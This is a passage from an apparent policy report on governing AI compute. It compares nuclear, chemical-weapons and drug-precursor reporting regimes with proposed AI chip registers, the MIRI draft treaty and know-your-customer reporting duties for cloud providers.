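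The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 66/2006* (2006) sets the limits for small quantities. For ores and source materials, the limit is one tonne of uranium or thorium per transaction and five tonnes a year. For plutonium, uranium-235 and uranium-233, it is 200 grams per transaction and 1,000 grams a year. A laboratory can therefore buy 200 grams of plutonium five times in a year, but it needs a contract signed by the agency for a sixth purchase. The annual limit prevents a single buyer from splitting a large order indefinitely, but it applies to each user, and the regulation does not address whether two subsidiaries of one company share it.

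A compute law could borrow the rule that unfiled contracts are void. A cloud provider would not sign a two-year contract for 50,000 chips if it couldn't enforce payment, so both sides would have a reason to file even if officials never looked for offenders. The law could make a contract enforceable once the parties had filed it, without giving the office power to reject it. The agency's confidentiality rule would be less suitable because it bars disclosure to third parties without the contracting parties' written permission, which would stop a compute office from passing its findings to export-control officials.

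### How the IAEA checks national accounts

A signed contract doesn't show whether the fuel arrived or where it is now. The European Commission tracks the material itself under a separate chapter of the Euratom treaty, so even in the EU one office holds the contracts and another holds the material accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors and checks such accounts worldwide. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept its checks on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

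The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes a system in which plant operators keep records for each "material balance area", usually a plant or part of one, where they can measure everything that enters or leaves. A national or regional authority compiles these into reports, which the IAEA compares with the operators' records and its own measurements.

A state's first report lists all the nuclear material it must declare. After that, the state files an inventory-change report within 30 days of the end of any month in which material moved. If a plant ships a drum of uranium on 3 March, the report is due by 30 April. The report identifies the batch, its contents, the date, the sending area and the receiver. When operators take stock, the state reports the result and lists every batch on hand within 30 days.

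The stocktake shows how much material is unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. Its books should show 520. If a stocktake finds 518.5, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kilograms.

Some difference between recorded and measured stocks, known as material unaccounted for (MUF), is normal for powders, liquids and gases, because measurements are imprecise and some material stays in the equipment. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.3 per cent at a uranium fuel plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If a separation plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakes, 1 per cent would be 8 kilograms, which the IAEA estimates could be enough for a bomb. Accounting alone can't rule out a theft at a plant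 that size, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and laboratory samples. For fuel assemblies and other items that operators can count, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating.

**Comparing the two ends of a shipment.** If the sender records 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, the "shipper/receiver difference" is 5 kilograms. A single difference may be only a measurement error. But a thief could take a little from every shipment, and each loss would look like such an error, so the IAEA also adds up the differences over time.

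A state must also notify the IAEA of any planned export above one "effective kilogram", normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. Shipments to the same country within three months count together. The effective kilogram weights material by its usefulness for weapons, much as TPP weights chips by their speed. One effective kilogram equals 1 kilogram of plutonium, 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

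Companies send these notices to their national authority rather than to the IAEA. In the United States, they notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose *Circumstances requiring advance notification* uses the same threshold of one effective kilogram for exports to countries without nuclear weapons. China has agreed to give the IAEA similar information about its exports, although as a nuclear-weapon state it does not have to accept full safeguards.

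The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which needs further processing. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so 8 kilograms is a planning assumption, not a physical minimum. Euratom's small-quantities exemption allows one user 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, an eighth of the significant quantity.

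The significant quantity is the amount of missing material that inspectors must be able to detect, whether it disappears at once or in small amounts over many months. States also report smaller amounts, since they account for plutonium by the gram.

The IAEA times its checks by how quickly someone could turn each material into bomb parts. It estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, so checking the metal once a year would be far too slow. The estimates are longer for plutonium in spent fuel (1 to 3 months) and low-enriched uranium (3 to 12 months).

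In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered that some states had nuclear material and activities at sites they had never declared. Comparing the states' accounts would not have revealed them, because all the declared material was accounted for. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model "additional protocol". States that accept it report on research, manufacturing and exports of certain equipment, and admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA also checks their reports against satellite images, trade statistics and information from other governments.

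### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar arrangement to materials with far more ordinary uses. Each of its more than 190 member states designates a national authority, which collects information from companies and sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The convention divides the main chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas and a few chemicals used to make them, all of which have little peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

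A member may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, except for tiny medical amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. If only one notice arrives, the OPCW can ask about the other before the chemical moves. The receiver may not pass the chemical on to a third country. Both members also include the transfer in a yearly declaration. No member may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

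Trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals is monitored much less closely. Within 90 days of the end of each year, each state declares how much of each chemical it imported from and exported to every other country. A shipment on 2 January 2026 need not be declared until the end of March 2027. The declarations are national totals, so the OPCW can't match individual shipments as the IAEA can.

The OPCW has repeatedly published evidence that exporting and importing countries declare different totals for the same trade. Suppose country A declares exports of 100 tonnes of a chemical to country B, and B declares imports of 60. The other 40 tonnes may have left in December and arrived in January. B's customs office may have recorded a mixture under another code, or some importers may not have known they had to report. The chemical may also have gone to someone who should not have it, but the totals don't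 show which of these happened.

In 2008 the member states agreed guidelines that defined imports and exports by physical movement across a border and excluded goods in transit. This removed one cause of disagreement, but discrepancies continued. Even with a treaty, inspectors and a national authority in nearly every country, comparing importing and exporting countries' reports of ordinary trade has been a poor way to detect violations. The many innocent mismatches take up officials' time and make it harder to spot a mismatch caused by a violation.

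### PEN Online

The main check on chemicals used to make illegal drugs happens before they are exported. Under the 1988 UN drug-trafficking convention, an importing country can ask for notice before anyone ships it certain precursors, such as ephedrine, which traffickers turn into methamphetamine. The International Narcotics Control Board, a UN treaty body, launched PEN Online in 2006 to carry these pre-export notifications.

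A company that wants to export, say, two tonnes of ephedrine applies to its national authority. The authority enters the substance, quantity, exporter, importer and expected date in PEN Online, with a deadline for a reply. The importing country's authority can check whether the buyer exists, has a licence and plausibly needs two tonnes. If it objects, the exporting country's authority would normally stop the shipment.

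More than 160 governments have registered, and exporting countries send tens of thousands of notifications a year. The system's weakness is that some governments rarely answer, and the board has urged them for years to use it more actively. If no answer comes by the deadline, the exporting country can allow the shipment. A missing reply may mean that the importing authority checked the buyer and was satisfied, or that nobody read the notification.

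| | What the report covers | When it is due | How officials compare the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom Supply Agency | each supply contract | 10 working days after signing | both parties sign one document |
| IAEA inventory changes | each batch that moves | 30 days after the end of the month | sender's and receiver's figures for the batch |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | each planned transfer | 30 days before it | a notice from each government |
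| Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | a year's trade with each country | 90 days after the end of the year | each government's total |
| PEN Online | each planned shipment | before export | the importing government checks the notice |

### Applying these systems to AI chips

AI chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in bulk because an operator can count them. The IAEA's rule for fuel assemblies, that the amount unaccounted for should be zero, would therefore apply. If a US exporter reports 10,000 H100s and the Malaysian buyer declares 8,000, as in the earlier example, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

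Serial numbers would make the comparison more precise. Suppose the buyer declares all 10,000 chips but has sold 2,000 of them and put older chips in their place. The total would still match the declaration, but 2,000 serial numbers would not. The IAEA faces a similar problem when a state replaces missing fuel with dummy assemblies. Checking serial numbers works only if nobody can tamper with them. Several proposals for chip registers borrow from these nuclear methods.

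The chemical totals show the risk of governments exchanging only annual figures. The United States and Malaysia could avoid many false alarms by comparing records of each shipment and allowing for goods in transit. They could also exchange notices before export, as countries do through PEN Online. The servers for 10,000 H100s need nearly 13 megawatts, so if the buyer's site had only a 3-megawatt connection, Malaysian officials could object before the chips left the United States. Few companies buy chips on that scale, so a ministry would have far less excuse for leaving notices unanswered than a drug-control office that receives hundreds.

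The location of chips is less informative to officials than the location of uranium, because a developer can rent and use chips in another country, while a power company can't burn fuel stored abroad. The closest nuclear precedent for reporting a rental is Euratom's notice of enrichment services, because it identifies both the company doing the processing and its customer. But the customer's uranium travels to the plant and back, so inspectors can measure it. A training run leaves little that a border official could check besides the provider's billing records.

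The larger difference is that compute has no equivalent of a significant quantity. The IAEA can start from the mass of plutonium needed for a bomb and work out how large a loss its inspectors must detect and how quickly. Nobody can calculate the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI model in this way. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, while the physics of fission stays the same. A small cluster can also finish a large training run if it runs for long enough, whereas a stock of plutonium below the significant quantity of 8 kilograms does not grow with time. A compute threshold therefore has to combine a number of chips with an assumption about time, and someone has to keep revising both.

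That is a strong objection to treating any compute threshold as the line between safe and dangerous, but a weaker one to using a threshold for reporting. The chemical convention requires companies to declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, although much less than 30 tonnes of phosgene could kill many people. The threshold keeps the paperwork manageable and directs inspectors to the large plants. A compute threshold could do the same if officials didn't treat everything below it as safe.

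Any system modelled on these would need inspections, because a buyer and seller can agree to file matching false reports, and an undeclared site produces no reports. But inspectors would not necessarily need to see what a data centre was running. The IAEA lets a state draw a special accounting boundary around a process that contains commercial secrets, so inspectors can measure what goes in and out without studying the process. Inspectors could count the chips in a building in a similar way.

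States would also need a reason to take part. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if that material is under IAEA safeguards, so a country that wants fuel has to accept the accounting. The United States has similar leverage over countries that want its chips. When BIS reviews licence applications for Malaysia and the four other listed countries, it could consider whether the importing country's government declares incoming chips.

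## Proposals for a register of AI chips

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre needs a record to compare the count with. The buyer's own report is unreliable for this, because the buyer may have resold some of the chips or never reported them. Several writers have therefore proposed a register that would record each chip at the factory and every later change of owner.

An early source of the idea is Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which is mainly about checking how developers use their chips. Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally store snapshots of their work, according to a 2023 *Asterisk* essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity. A regulator could later check the snapshots against the training run the developer declared. But a developer could hand over perfect records for 10,000 chips and train a second model on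 5,000 chips it hadn't mentioned. Shavit's framework therefore also needs a directory of chip owners, according to Adam Jones's *OHGOOD* (2024).

### How a register would work

OHGOOD stands for the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, an international non-profit that Jones proposes to keep the register. It would record four kinds of event:

- When a maker produces a chip, it sends the register a unique identifier and the chip's details.
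- When a chip changes hands, the register hears within about seven days. The buyer has to confirm the sale, since otherwise a seller could name a buyer that never received the chip.
- When a cloud provider rents out chips, it reports the rental within about seven days of the start and adds the end date once it knows it.
- When an owner destroys or loses chips, or a thief takes them, the owner reports that too. A large number might lead to an investigation.

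Each organisation would prove its identity when it opened an account and name the people who ultimately own it. If a developer rented 30,000 H100s from one provider and its subsidiary rented another 30,000 from a second, both providers would report the rentals, and the register could link the two customers through their shared owners.

The proposals cover the relocation of chips in less detail. Jones leaves recording a chip's exact location, such as its data centre, to a later version of the register. Until then, an inspector would have to ask the owner where the chip is.

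Someone who buys one graphics card for games would no longer appear in the register, but the retailer's order number would stay on file so that investigators could trace the card if it turned up in a large cluster.

**Identifiers.** Most makers already put serial numbers on their chips, and Jones would start with those. A better identifier would be hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. A secret key inside the chip could help with all three. The register would send the chip a random number to sign with its key, then check the signature, so a copied serial number wouldn't be enough. Separate security chips that can do this cost under a dollar, according to Jones. In an AI chip, the key would have to be on the main piece of silicon, because an owner could move a separate part to another device. A valid signature shows that the genuine chip is running but doesn't, by itself,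 show its location.

Officials could verify the register with spot checks instead of inspecting every chip. They would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a share p of the chips is missing and officials check n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2,000 of 10,000 chips are missing, checking 20 will reveal a missing chip about 99 times in 100. If only 100 are missing, officials need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. They also have to visit an owner's sites at the same time, or the owner could move chips between them.

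**Deposits.** Jones proposes that the maker pay a refundable deposit of perhaps 5 per cent of a chip's price, which later owners would get back in five yearly instalments. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. If an instalment went unclaimed, officials would question the last known owner. The scheme is attractive because only a few chip makers would have to join at first. But a smuggler who could resell the chip for 10 per cent above its price would still profit after forfeiting the deposit. A larger deposit would deter more smuggling but make chips harder for new companies to afford, a risk Jones acknowledges even at 5 per cent.

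### A register run by the United States

A national register would be easier to start than an international one. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run one. Chipmakers would register each high-end chip they produced, and companies would report each transfer. The proposal leaves out special security hardware, which Convergence Analysis considers difficult to build and probably possible to bypass.

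Registering new chips looks manageable. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS would need to work with only two or three companies. Most other designers keep their chips and rent out time on them. These designers would have no sales to report, so the register would include their chips only if it also covered production for a company's own use.

The president could order BIS to create the register immediately but could not normally give the bureau more money. Convergence Analysis describes BIS as severely underfunded and doubts that it could enforce the policy without help from Congress. A statute could supply the funds, but the group thinks gridlock makes one unlikely in the near future. The next president could also revoke an executive order, as happened to the 2023 order that required companies to report large computing clusters.

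Transfers between two foreign companies pose the hardest legal problem for a register. The United States already applies its export controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, through the foreign direct product rule. Convergence Analysis proposes expanding that rule to require reports of foreign resales, and threatening to cut off companies that refuse. It expects allies to object to the reach of American surveillance.

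The group predicts that chip smuggling would fall quickly. This is plausible for established dealers, who want to keep buying from Nvidia, because investigators would trace a chip found in China to its last registered owner. A shell company that buys once, resells and closes has much less to lose. The group also expects registration to do little harm to innovation, since it would not itself restrict anyone's purchases. The group thought the Biden administration would probably be interested, but the administration chose licensing instead, with the AI Diffusion Rule.

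### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed international proposal comes from MIRI, the nonprofit that asked for stricter testing under the senators' 2024 framework. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that such an AI could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe. Their treaty would ban most training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The register is meant to make those limits enforceable, so it is much stricter than one meant only to inform a government.

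Governments would have to register every "covered chip cluster", meaning AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents that are in one place, have links totalling more than 25 Gbit/s between machines, or work together over a network. The threshold is 253,440 TPP, and the limit in the US export rule is about 47 times higher. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would count as a covered cluster.

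Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because of how long a forbidden run would take. In 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to fall to eight, though a lower threshold would make hidden clusters harder to find.

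Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any AI chip moved, at home or abroad. Moves would also need approval, except in an emergency. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which would prevent owners from writing off chips and keeping them.

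The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and network connections. It would not have to list the owner or the customer. A government could therefore register 60,000 H100s in two buildings without naming the developer that rented them all. Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring at each site to detect forbidden training, whoever is responsible. An office trying to learn who was acquiring compute would also need Jones's ownership and rental records.

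### Who would run it

Companies would report to an authority in their own country, which would pass the information to an international Coalition Technical Body. This resembles the arrangement for nuclear material, but the United States and China would have much more control. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that appoints the technical body's head and can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body could lower the cluster threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

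The plan requires both the United States and China to join. They are the centres of frontier AI development, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect most other countries to follow if these two agree, because non-members generally could not buy AI chips. They also concede that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt.

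### Searching for undeclared chips

Officials would look for the largest clusters first, since those could finish a forbidden run soonest. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates, again assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | When officials should have found it | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 | easy |
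| 10,000 | about 28 hours | day 1 | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | challenging |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline is roughly the time the owner would need to break the limit. This schedule conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to find everything. By the paper's estimates, a government that searched honestly could be in breach for more than a year and a half because of its smallest clusters.

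Officials would begin the search by comparing several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors with owners' declarations. Satellites and electricity records would help them find large sites. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose heavy power use could conceal a data centre. For smaller clusters, police could pose as buyers or sellers, and governments could pay people to hand chips in. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and could seek asylum.

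Chips already on the black market would be a particular problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The sellers' records would show where many of those chips were last sold, but not where they are now.

A government could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so as long as the council consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still rely on spies, satellites and routine checks at declared sites, but the veto weakens the inspections that are meant to provide the most reassurance.

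### Old chips and unregistered makers

A register that began at the factory would miss every chip already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that this gap would matter even if new chips soon greatly outnumbered old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unregistered chips, not their share of the total. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100s could pass their limit in just over a day, even if the register held a hundred times as many. Old chips matter less to an office interested only in runs of 10²⁶ operations, since the same stock would take about four months to complete one. Under either threshold, the office could require current owners to declare their chips, as the 2023 US order did by including the word "possess".

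Chipmakers outside the system are a bigger problem for a national register. BIS can pressure Nvidia, but it has little power over a Chinese company that makes chips for Chinese customers. The MIRI draft would require direct monitoring of factories, including those that make the specialised memory AI chips need, and a halt to AI chip production wherever monitoring wasn't possible. Monitoring would also cover chips that a company designs for its own use. The plan depends on China opening its factories and Taiwan opening TSMC's. The draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

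### Secrecy, small owners and other uses

Jones would make the whole register public by default, arguing that this would build trust and make dangerous uses harder to hide. He points out that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. A public list of every chip purchase and rental would show rivals how fast a developer was expanding, though, whereas a reactor's location reveals little about its owner's business plans. Jones also worries that thieves could combine the register with ship and flight data to find valuable shipments, and suggests delaying or removing some details. A closed register that governments could search would avoid most of these problems.

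Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would protect commercial secrets from outsiders but pass everything it received to both the United States and China. Chinese officials could therefore see where an American company's clusters were and how it had connected them. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks but describes the risks of an uncontrolled race as worse.

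The effect on ordinary users depends on the threshold. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* recommends excluding small-scale compute, and Jones calculates that a register limited to high-end data-centre AI chips would leave out 99.99974 per cent of semiconductor chips. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt nearly all individuals but cover start-ups and university laboratories. Those with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their machines to a monitored facility and use them remotely, a far heavier burden than filing a form.

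Supporters openly want to use the register for other purposes. Jones would use it to help governments cut off companies that repeatedly broke the rules, and Convergence Analysis notes that it would make it easier to limit how much compute an organisation may have. The MIRI draft allows sabotage, seizure and military strikes as a last resort against forbidden AI projects, and a register of locations would help governments choose targets. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers and shared control as safeguards. They add that a private company with a superintelligent AI would be a greater threat to freedom, but that argument will only persuade people who expect such an AI to be possible soon. For a register with a more modest aim, the statute could list the permitted uses and require new legislation to add another.

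Better algorithms would make any fixed cluster threshold outdated. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the cluster that officials need to watch would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, which is why their treaty would also ban much AI research. Without such a ban, a register would become less reliable for finding dangerous models, but it could still show who had the most compute.

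### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have adopted any of these registers. Later proposals include the global registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI research, so it adds little independent support.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin with limited declarations of their AI hardware, followed by confidential yearly exchanges of data-centre locations and capacities. The closest measure now in force is a BIS requirement that exporters report monthly on shipments to US-owned recipients in five countries. Exporters do not have to list each chip's serial number, so BIS can count the chips an exporter sent to Malaysia but could not use the report to recognise one that later turned up in China.

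## Rented, in-house and foreign compute: who should report

The monthly reports that exporters send to BIS name the company that receives the chips, but that company may never train a model. Suppose a developer in country A needs 60,000 H100s for 90 days. It rents them from a cloud provider that is based in country C and runs them in a data centre in country B. The provider leases the chips for five years from another company in C, which bought them from a server maker there. If the law requires the buyer to report, the leasing company files a notice, and nobody mentions the developer.

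The developer in this example could train a model large enough to be reportable under the 2023 US order, which set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent of peak speed, to perform that many operations. The estimate looks cautious. Taking peak speed as the H100's 16-bit speed without sparsity, the developer passes the threshold after 57 days and reaches about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations after 90.

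### Why the buyer is often the wrong company

Cloud rental is the simplest case. Anthropic has long rented computing power from Amazon and Google, and in October 2025 it announced that it would expand its use of Google's chips to as many as one million. A record of chip purchases would not show that Anthropic was using these chips.

A developer may also reserve compute years before anyone buys the chips. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion for computing power over roughly five years, starting in 2027. If chip buyers had to report, Oracle would report the chips as it bought them, possibly two years or more after promising them to OpenAI.

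In colocation, one company owns the chips and another runs the building that houses them. In 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave signed 12-year contracts to put its own servers in data centres run by Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company. An official who started from the building permit or the electricity bill would find Core Scientific, which neither owns those chips nor rents them to developers.

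Resale adds another company between the chips and the user. Reuters reported in June 2025, citing unnamed sources, that CoreWeave would supply computing power to Google's cloud division, which would resell it to OpenAI. CoreWeave could truthfully report Google as its customer without naming OpenAI. The November 2026 BIS rule on chips held abroad raises the same difficulty. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) tells companies to ask who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing.

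Financing vehicles are companies that investors set up to own particular assets. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that one would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to Elon Musk's xAI for a data centre in Memphis. The buyer in such a deal is a shell company that has lenders and shareholders but employs no engineers.

Some companies design their own chips. Google designs its TPUs, pays other firms to help develop and manufacture them, and installs them in its own data centres. It trained its Gemini 3 model on TPUs. A law about sales of AI chips might not treat Google's payments to its manufacturing partners as purchases, in which case Google, one of the world's largest users of AI compute, would have little to report.

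### Four possible duties, applied to one deal

A legislature could put the duty to report on any of the companies in the three-country example. Assume for now that every country has the same law and that each company obeys it.

| Who has the duty | Who files | What the notice shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | the server maker, in C | the sale of 60,000 chips to the leasing company | the provider and the developer |
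| Owners | the leasing company, in C | who owns the chips and which provider leases them | the developer |
| Providers | the cloud provider, in C | the developer's name, the site, the number of chips and the rental period | the developer's compute from other suppliers, and what it trains |
| Acquirers | the developer, in A | the developer's total compute and its plans | any independent check on those figures |

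The notices also differ in how long they stay useful. When the 90 days end, the provider may rent the same chips to a different developer. The leasing company still owns the chips and the provider still leases them, so neither the seller's notice nor the owner's notice changes. An office that relied on those two notices would not learn that the user had changed, although its record of the hardware would still be accurate.

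The acquirer's duty is broader than the table shows. If an acquirer is anyone who gains ownership or control, the leasing company acquired the chips when it bought them, and the provider acquired them when it leased them. All three companies would have to file, and adding up their notices would give 180,000 chips when there are only 60,000.

### The case for making providers report

Compute providers deal directly with users and already record what they use. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government build on this by requiring providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks must. The scheme would apply only to customers whose total computing operations passed a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4. They expected the scheme to cover only a handful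 of models at first.

The provider would first establish who the customer is, using proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. It would identify the people who ultimately own or control the customer and check their details against government records. It would also ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublets it to.

After that, the provider would monitor usage. Because it bills by the chip-hour, it can estimate total operations from the bill. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so that the checks are complete before the customer reaches it. They argue that customers would rarely take the provider by surprise, because chips are scarce and anyone who wants thousands of them usually has to negotiate with its sales staff.

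Providers would send the government only the cases that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a customer with close links to a country of concern or one asking for far more compute than current models need. They would keep records of the rest. An office trying to learn who is acquiring compute would need a routine notice of every contract above the threshold, because an ordinary domestic developer renting 60,000 chips might not match any high-risk profile.

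Heim and colleagues propose a wider role for providers, who would protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims and, in some cases, cut customers off. These duties would cover domestic customers too, since a dangerous model could as easily come from an American developer as a foreign one.

One suggestion that would strengthen a plain reporting system is for providers to ask a developer for proof that it has notified the government before giving it access to a very large cluster. This would not amount to a licence, because the office would only have to issue a receipt. A developer that had forgotten to file, or hoped to go unnoticed, would have to file before it could use the cluster.

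Egan and Heim also think a duty on providers is more precise than a control on chip sales. The exporting government has little control over a chip after it leaves the country, whereas a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time. This is an argument for controls, but it also gives some support to reporting, because the provider keeps learning about the customer's use throughout the rental.

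One objection to relying on providers is that a developer can divide its work among several of them, so that each sees only part of it. Egan and Heim would let providers compare customer lists, but US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. They suggest official guidance, legislation, or private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A single reporting point would avoid this legal problem because providers would send their notices to the government instead of to each other.

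Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out compute, so a duty to ask about a customer's plans would give them a legal reason to question their competitors. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be small because the duty would apply to only a few companies, but those few include direct rivals. A safer rule would have the provider report the customer, chips and dates, and the developer describe its plans directly to the government.

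Providers might not comply with a reporting law. Egan and Heim point out that US regulators did not enforce the bank-reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks obeyed them. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

**Companies that supply themselves.** Heim and colleagues would treat a company that runs its own data centres as a compute provider, so internal use would not exempt it. Egan and Heim support the idea but think it would probably need new legal authority, because the powers they wanted to build on apply to cloud companies. The event that triggers a report would also have to change, because a company that designs its own chips has no rental contract and perhaps no purchase. The law could require it to give notice when it orders the chips from the manufacturer and again when it switches on the cluster.

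When a company uses its own chips, it is both the provider and the developer, so no customer has a second record. The chip manufacturer could report how many chips it had delivered, and the electricity supplier could confirm the power connection. Neither would know what the company was training, so the government would depend more on the company's honesty than it would for rented chips.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

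Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already collect much of what a reporting system would need:

| Information | Do providers have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | yes | yes, much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours used | yes, for billing | hardly, if at all |
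| Power use and traffic between machines | yes, for maintenance | partly, probably by slowing the work |
| How busy each chip is | some do | partly, probably by slowing the work |
| Code, training data and model settings | not normally | not applicable |

The billing records set an upper limit on how much computation the customer did. In the three-country example, they show 60,000 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. Running at full 16-bit speed the whole time, those chips would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the provider knows the developer had enough compute to pass 10²⁶, but not whether it did.

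Even the more realistic total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations need not have gone into one model. Egan and Heim note that development involves many trial runs, so total usage can be two to four times the compute in the main training run. On those figures, the main run would have taken between 3.9 × 10²⁵ and 7.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer could truthfully say it had no model above the threshold.

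Patterns of use can help distinguish large training runs from answering users' queries. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95 per cent accuracy in telling apart AI workloads across ten model designs.

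That result probably overstates how well the method would work in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and none of the jobs belonged to a customer trying to hide. Even at a 5 per cent error rate, a provider that checked 200 large jobs would misclassify about ten, and each mistake could lead to a false report to the government. Heim and colleagues would have customers declare what they were doing. The provider would then check each declaration with the software and ask further questions if the results didn't match.

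The provider needs to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Suppose a developer trains a model on 60,000 of one provider's chips for 30 days, then moves it to another provider and trains it for 30 more days on the same number of chips. At 34 per cent of peak, each provider records about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below 10²⁶, but training the model has taken more than 10²⁶ in total. A rule that covered any customer using 50,000 chips at once would require both providers to report.

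Billing records do not show what data the developer used or whether the model is dangerous. Some newer chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that could let a customer prove a specific fact about a job without revealing its code or data. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has yet fully tested this approach in commercial use, but a duty to report acquisitions does not require it.

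### The proposed US rule on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department tried to make providers report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined instructions from two presidents. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. President Biden's 2023 order added foreign customers who train large AI models.

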